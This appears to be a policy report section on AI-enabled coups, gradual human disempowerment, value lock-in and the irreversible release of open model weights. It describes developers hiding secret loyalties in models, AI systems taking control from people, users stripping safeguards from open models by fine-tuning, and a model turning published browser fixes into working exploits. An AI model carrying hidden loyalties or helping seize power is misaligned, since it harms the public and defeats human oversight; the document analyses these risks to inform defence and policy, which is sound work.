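Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, any one of whom could expose it, and each has a 99.5% chance of going along. The chance that they all do is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI systems replace 950 of them, the chance that the remaining 50 all go along is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. These figures exaggerate the effect because a real coup can survive some refusals, but they show why plotters would want to replace people with obedient AI systems.

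Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways a small group could gain this advantage. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A developer could build *secret loyalties* into systems that appear to serve everyone, and then wait until armies and ministries depend on them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. A group could combine these methods, since exclusive access to a very capable model would make it easier to hide loyalties in other models.

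Once in power, the group could use automated police and soldiers that don't refuse orders, and surveillance to detect revolts before they begin. AI workers could supply the revenue that rulers once had to get from citizens. The leader's death would still threaten the group's hold on power unless medicine delayed that death or AI systems went on enforcing the leader's instructions afterwards.

Outside rivals are harder to remove. If a group seized one country while others remained free, the loss would be at most what Pols and Romijn call locally irreversible. It would become permanent for humanity only if the regime conquered or dominated the rest of the world, or if similar regimes took over everywhere.

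To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. Shared access would restore some of the old need for cooperation, because other institutions could respond if one acted alone.

An outsider who misuses a released model is unlikely to take over a state this way. The plotters need a position inside a government, an army or a leading AI company, and an advantage their opponents lack. A model that anyone can download gives them no exclusive access, and it might help opponents organise or detect the plot. But a developer could hide a loyalty in a model before releasing it, and governments might adopt the model because it was free. The danger would then come from the developer rather than from people misusing the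 model.

### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without a plot or a disobedient AI. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and companies need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour has earned about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AI could do nearly all the work better and more cheaply, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

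Strikes would give workers less leverage if labour's share of output fell. In a standard economic model, output is proportional to the amount of labour raised to the power of labour's share. If half of all workers strike when that share is 60%, output falls by about 34% (1 − 0.5^0.6). If the share has fallen to 5%, the same strike reduces output by only about 3%. A government would probably make concessions to end the first strike but might wait for the second to finish.

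Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets its income from oil or other resources. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes tends to be less answerable to them. Even dictators risk disobedience if they badly mistreat the population their police and soldiers come from, and automated security forces would also remove that check.

Competition would push every country and company to give up human control. A firm that insisted on human approval for each decision would lose business to faster firms, and a state that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind its neighbours. Outside rivals have often brought down oppressive regimes, but in this account they would put countries that tried to preserve human control at a disadvantage.

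Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture can make each other worse as easily as they can correct each other. For example, if AI took people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but people would then rely on the state for their income when the state no longer needed them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

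Losing control could be fairly comfortable at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people might be richer than today but have little say over the direction of the economy or the law. In *absolute disempowerment*, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become "effectively irreversible" and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and making democratic institutions faster. But they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries and firms would have strong reasons to evade them.

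Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people seem strangely passive in this account. He argues that it includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it. Workers who saw their jobs disappearing might form parties, strike or demand bans long before AI could replace them all. They might act on what they expected AI to do, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it. Jedlička therefore predicts sudden turns, reversals and perhaps serious conflict instead of a smooth decline. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, similarly replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

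These objections make the outcome less likely, but they don't show that people could reverse it once it had happened. The right to vote gives people less power if officials can ignore the result without consequences, so the timing of resistance matters. If labour's share of output fell from 60% by three percentage points a year, it would take 16 years to reach 12%. A country with elections every four years would hold about four in that time, while workers still had considerable leverage. A much faster transition might leave voters only one election.

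This gradual loss would come from ordinary, legal use of AI, so misuse of released models has little to do with it. How governments and large companies, including AI developers, use AI seems much more important. Free models might speed up the loss by making automation cheaper, or slow it by letting people and small firms own the AI they use, instead of leaving the profits and decisions to a few companies.

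### Could AI make a regime last forever?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They call this outcome *lock-in*. The institution could be a dictatorship, a democracy or any other that wanted to preserve its values.

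An institution would first need a detailed record of its values. Later generations can reinterpret a written constitution, but an AI system that understood the founders' intentions could determine how those intentions would apply to a new case. Other AI systems would then carry out its judgements. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes much the same process, in which decision-makers write a constitution, give an AGI the goal of enforcing it, and grant the AGI the power to do so.

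The record would also have to survive unchanged. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, each with a 1% chance per year of corruption, and restores any damaged copy once a year from the version that most copies share. The values are lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about

10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

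With 15 copies, the chance is less than one in a trillion. The institution could also check its AI workers against the record and replace any whose goals had drifted.

A regime that used such a system to control the world's armed forces and economy would have dealt with all five threats in the earlier table. Its AI rulers wouldn't die, its forces wouldn't defect, a revolt would face overwhelming force, it would have no outside rivals, and it wouldn't need human workers. Past tyrannies are weaker evidence than they seem because they all depended on mortal leaders and human subordinates.

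The argument still depends on technology that nobody has demonstrated. A dictator who wanted to rule through AI would have to solve the alignment problem well enough for the solution to last for centuries. Copying would preserve any mistake in the original. If the systems misunderstood the dictator's wishes, the regime might lose power to its own AI, which would end the dictatorship without necessarily returning power to the people.

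Rivals would probably have AI as well. Suppose the regime begins with a tenth of the world's output and its economy grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would outproduce the rest of the world in less than ten years. If the others grew by 25% a year, the regime would need about 56 years, giving them far more time to form alliances, steal the technology or negotiate limits. A permanent world regime therefore requires either a large and lasting lead or an agreement among the leading powers to share control.

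Even some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he described lock-in as a weak point of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later provided a more detailed argument, but no experimental evidence. Forethought's author isn't very confident that the proposed mechanisms will appear, but thinks they are likely enough to justify work on them.

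Nobody could confirm in advance that a regime was permanent, and its survival would provide evidence only slowly. Suppose observers initially give a new regime a 1% chance of being permanent and otherwise expect it to have a 1% chance of ending each year. After it has lasted a century, they should raise their estimate that it is permanent to only about 3%. After 500 years, the estimate would be about 61%, but by then it would be far too late to prevent the lock-in.

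People can measure the loss of particular safeguards much sooner. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Governments could also test whether essential services still work when staff switch off the AI systems for a few days. Such a test would be far easier to arrange while people still had the authority to order it.

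## Why does irreversibility matter when model weights cannot be recalled?

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, is irreversible because anyone who has downloaded them can keep, change and share them indefinitely. By contrast, a government that switches off an AI system for a test can switch it back on. The harm that follows from publishing weights may still be reversible.

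### An irreversible release and an irreversible harm

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a closed model turns out to help criminals, its developer can block their accounts, add safeguards or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model can remove the download page, but existing copies keep working. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model on a few new examples, and some weaken them by accident while adapting the model for harmless purposes. Licences also offer little protection. Meta's terms ruled out military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

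An irreversible release can still lead to recoverable harm. Suppose someone uses an open model to break into a water company, and the staff restore service within a week and fix the flaw. The model is still available, but that attack no longer works. A closed model can be shut down, but if an attacker has already used it to make an organism that spreads in the wild, the shutdown won't remove the organism.

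The danger from a released model can also shrink over time. Suppose a release creates a 0.1% chance of permanent harm in its first year. If the risk stays at that level, it adds up to about 10% over a century. If better defences halve it every year, the total is only about 0.2%, however long the copies survive. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether defences can catch up.

### The parity argument

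A common argument for open release is that attackers and defenders gain about equally, which is called *offense-defense parity*. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. A release doubles the number of attempts, but defenders use the same model to halve each attempt's chance of success. On average, one attack a year still succeeds, and everyone gets the model's other benefits.

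Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, makes a similar case. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Delangue says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company's business depends on open models, but the example is real. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

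Parity therefore depends on how quickly defenders act, as well as on what the model can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 for each of six versions. Programmers had already fixed the flaws, but attackers could use the published fixes to find them.

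The argument also treats gains and losses as interchangeable. A model might greatly improve network security and slightly help someone design a pathogen. The two effects could balance in an estimate of the model's average value, but better network security would not help the people the pathogen infects.

### One hundred attempts

Now suppose that attackers make 100 independent attempts in total, each with a 1% chance of success. If the harm is recoverable, society suffers one loss on average, repairs the damage and learns how to prevent the next attack. If a single success is final, the chance of surviving all 100 attempts is

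0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The average number of successes is one in both cases, so a comparison of averages misses the difference.

Exact parity would leave this chance unchanged. With 200 attempts at 0.5% each, it is still about 37% (0.995²⁰⁰). The parity argument can therefore hold even for permanent harm, provided that defenders cancel out the added danger of that particular harm. But nobody can confirm before the release that they will. A rise in successful attacks would reveal a mistake about recoverable harm, and defenders could respond, but the first clear sign of a mistake about permanent harm might be the first successful attack.

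The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 100 fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The chance that an attack does permanent harm is probably much lower than 1% in most cases. An attempt to black out a city has practically no chance of ending civilisation, and repeating it a thousand times barely changes that.

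We can't learn much about such small probabilities from the record. If 100 attempts have all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures with no successes. If a success would kill everyone, any record that people can read will contain only failures.

The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attack is possible at all, and that each attempt then has a 10% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the chance of surviving all 100 is now about 90%, because there is a 90% chance that the attack cannot work for anyone. Such dependence is plausible when all the attackers start from the same released model and face the same technical obstacles.

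Attackers and defenders can both learn from failed attempts. Attackers who share what went wrong would make later attempts more dangerous. If defenders instead learned enough to halve the attackers' success rate after every ten attempts, the chance of surviving all 100 would rise from 37% to about 82%. When one success is final, defenders can learn only from failed attempts, so detecting and reporting them is important.

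### The value of waiting

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. As Sunstein explains, they argued that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to account for the options it removes. Claude Henry, a French economist, independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. Fisher later wrote that a reversible choice has this extra *option value* when the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

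Suppose a developer can release a model's weights now or wait a year (the amounts are invented, in billions of dollars). The open model brings benefits of 10 in each of two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does 150 of damage in the second year. Releasing it now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5.

That is better than never releasing it. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and release it only if it is safe, which is worth

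0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better by 4, even though it gives up the first year's benefits. If the developer could withdraw the weights after a year, releasing them now and withdrawing them if they proved dangerous would be even better, with a value of 10 + 9 = 19.

A developer can get some of that flexibility by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can still block users. If this provides benefits of 6 in the first year, the total is 15. Özcan and colleagues recommend this kind of tiered approach, in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

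Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime. In this example, if the tests catch just half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 2, which is less than the value of releasing now. The tests have to catch at least 71% of dangerous models to justify the delay. If the possible damage is 1,500 instead of 150, releasing now has a large negative value, and even a delayed release has negative value unless the tests catch about 94% of dangerous models. Permanent harm therefore strengthens the case for waiting and also raises the standard of evidence needed for release.

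### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. For open-weight models, that loss would be the benefits people miss while release is delayed.

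Cass Sunstein's *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* calls for special precautions against the worst case. One reason is that people fail to appreciate how much a very large loss matters even when it is unlikely. Another is that people sometimes face *uncertainty*, where they can't assign probabilities, rather than *risk*, where they can. The principle can also apply to recoverable harm, such as a pandemic with a very high death toll.

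Sunstein says that people who worry about irreversible harm take the attitude of "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". His main example is climate change, where waiting is risky because greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime. With open weights, the precaution is to wait before releasing a model, since the developer can't reverse the release.

### The case against precaution

Precaution has downsides, and some of them may be irreversible too. Sunstein gives the example of a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels and then relies more on nuclear power, which has its own dangers. If a developer withholds a model, researchers outside the largest companies can't examine its inner workings, and users in poorer countries may have to depend on a few foreign suppliers.

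*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that these drawbacks could outweigh even a very large number of deaths. It considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its guess is that releasing them openly would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a severe pandemic. It still concludes that release would probably do more good than harm, because open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both could reduce the chance of AI systems taking control from people, a chance the essay puts at about 30%.

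The estimate of 100,000 deaths is very rough. The essay puts the added chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At 30 million deaths per pandemic, a 0.1% chance gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a greater chance or worse pandemics. The benefit is even harder to estimate. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous to release. The essay also sets limits, predicting that open release will become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they can speed up the development of new biological weapons.

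A more general objection is that tiny invented probabilities can justify almost anything. Suppose someone claims that a new spreadsheet program has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. If extinction would prevent a million billion future lives, the expected loss is a million lives, which outweighs any benefit of the program. But someone else could claim that withholding the program has the same chance of causing extinction. The same calculation would then count equally against releasing the program and withholding it, though neither person has offered any evidence.

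The best reply is to apply the argument only where a credible route to permanent harm exists. Someone should be able to describe the main steps from the model to the harm, give some evidence that each is possible, and show that open release makes at least one substantially easier. The spreadsheet fails this test, but a model that could help a small team create a self-spreading organism unlike any in nature might pass.

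This test doesn't settle every case, because experts can disagree about what is credible and there may be routes nobody has thought of. But it keeps a made-up probability from deciding the matter by itself. It also requires people who want to restrict a model because of permanent harm to explain why the harm would be permanent, not just how many people it might kill.

### How laws treat reversibility

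The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that contribute to a *systemic risk*. This covers both permanent changes and lasting ones that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair, so it combines what this report calls permanent harm and slow-recovery harm. The list also includes *asymmetric impact*, meaning that a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

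These features help developers decide which risks to examine, but a risk can count as systemic without being irreversible. Under the code, developers should also consider how they release a model, how easily users could remove its safeguards, and the balance between offence and defence. The code therefore covers both kinds of irreversibility, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give either. Developers who sign it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, which is especially important for open-weight models because developers can do so little after release.

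California and New York define catastrophic harm partly by numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state later amended the law to bring it closer to California's. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither bans open release.

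Under thresholds like these, an attack that killed 60 people and did no lasting damage would count as catastrophic, just as extinction would. A slow, permanent change to an ecosystem might not count at first if it killed few people and damaged little property. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because most routes to permanent harm would pass 50 deaths long before the harm became permanent. Courts can also count deaths and dollars much more easily than lost future possibilities. But a developer can't use these thresholds to decide which of two risks above them deserves more caution.

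### What open models add to defence and repair

Defenders can run an open model on their own computers, without sending confidential network data to another company. This could help during an attack, when a utility may have disconnected from the internet, or when a closed model's safety checks wrongly flag defensive work as hacking. No supplier can withdraw the model halfway through a repair. Defenders can also adapt it to their own equipment. Open-weight models for defensive work include Cisco's Antares models, which search code for security flaws, according to The Next Web.

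These advantages, like those of defensive AI in general, are greatest where the harm is recoverable. The same release can therefore help defend against hackers but offer little protection against permanent biological harm.

### How much time a restriction buys

Keeping one model closed delays the spread of its capabilities only until an open model catches up. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag can therefore still mean a considerable difference in ability.

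The lag between closed and open models seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months. After testing GLM-5.2, AISI had estimated 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government body that also tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These estimates could be too low, since *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that estimates could be too high, because outside companies that host open models may run them badly.

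AISI warned that a shorter lag between closed and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. How much a few months help depends on what defenders have to do. Suppose they start preparing when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and an open model has the same ability four months later. If they need six months to find and fix the flaws in their software, they are exposed for two months instead of six. If they need three years to build up a stock of spare transformers, they are exposed for 32 months instead of 36. Vaccine makers took about 11 months to get from the published genome of the COVID-19 virus to the first authorised vaccines in Europe and America, so four months would have covered about a third of that time.

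A restriction lasts longer if more developers accept it. If one company holds back while another releases an equally capable model the next week, the restriction causes only a week's delay. An agreement among the leading open-weight developers, several of which are Chinese, could delay a particular ability by much more than four months, though each would have a commercial reason to break it.

Developers can also release a model without some of its most dangerous knowledge. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recommends removing hazardous virology from the training data and guesses that this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. The reduction wouldn't be larger because a determined attacker could put the data back. In the example of 100 attempts, halving the success rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise the chance of surviving them all from 37% to 61%.
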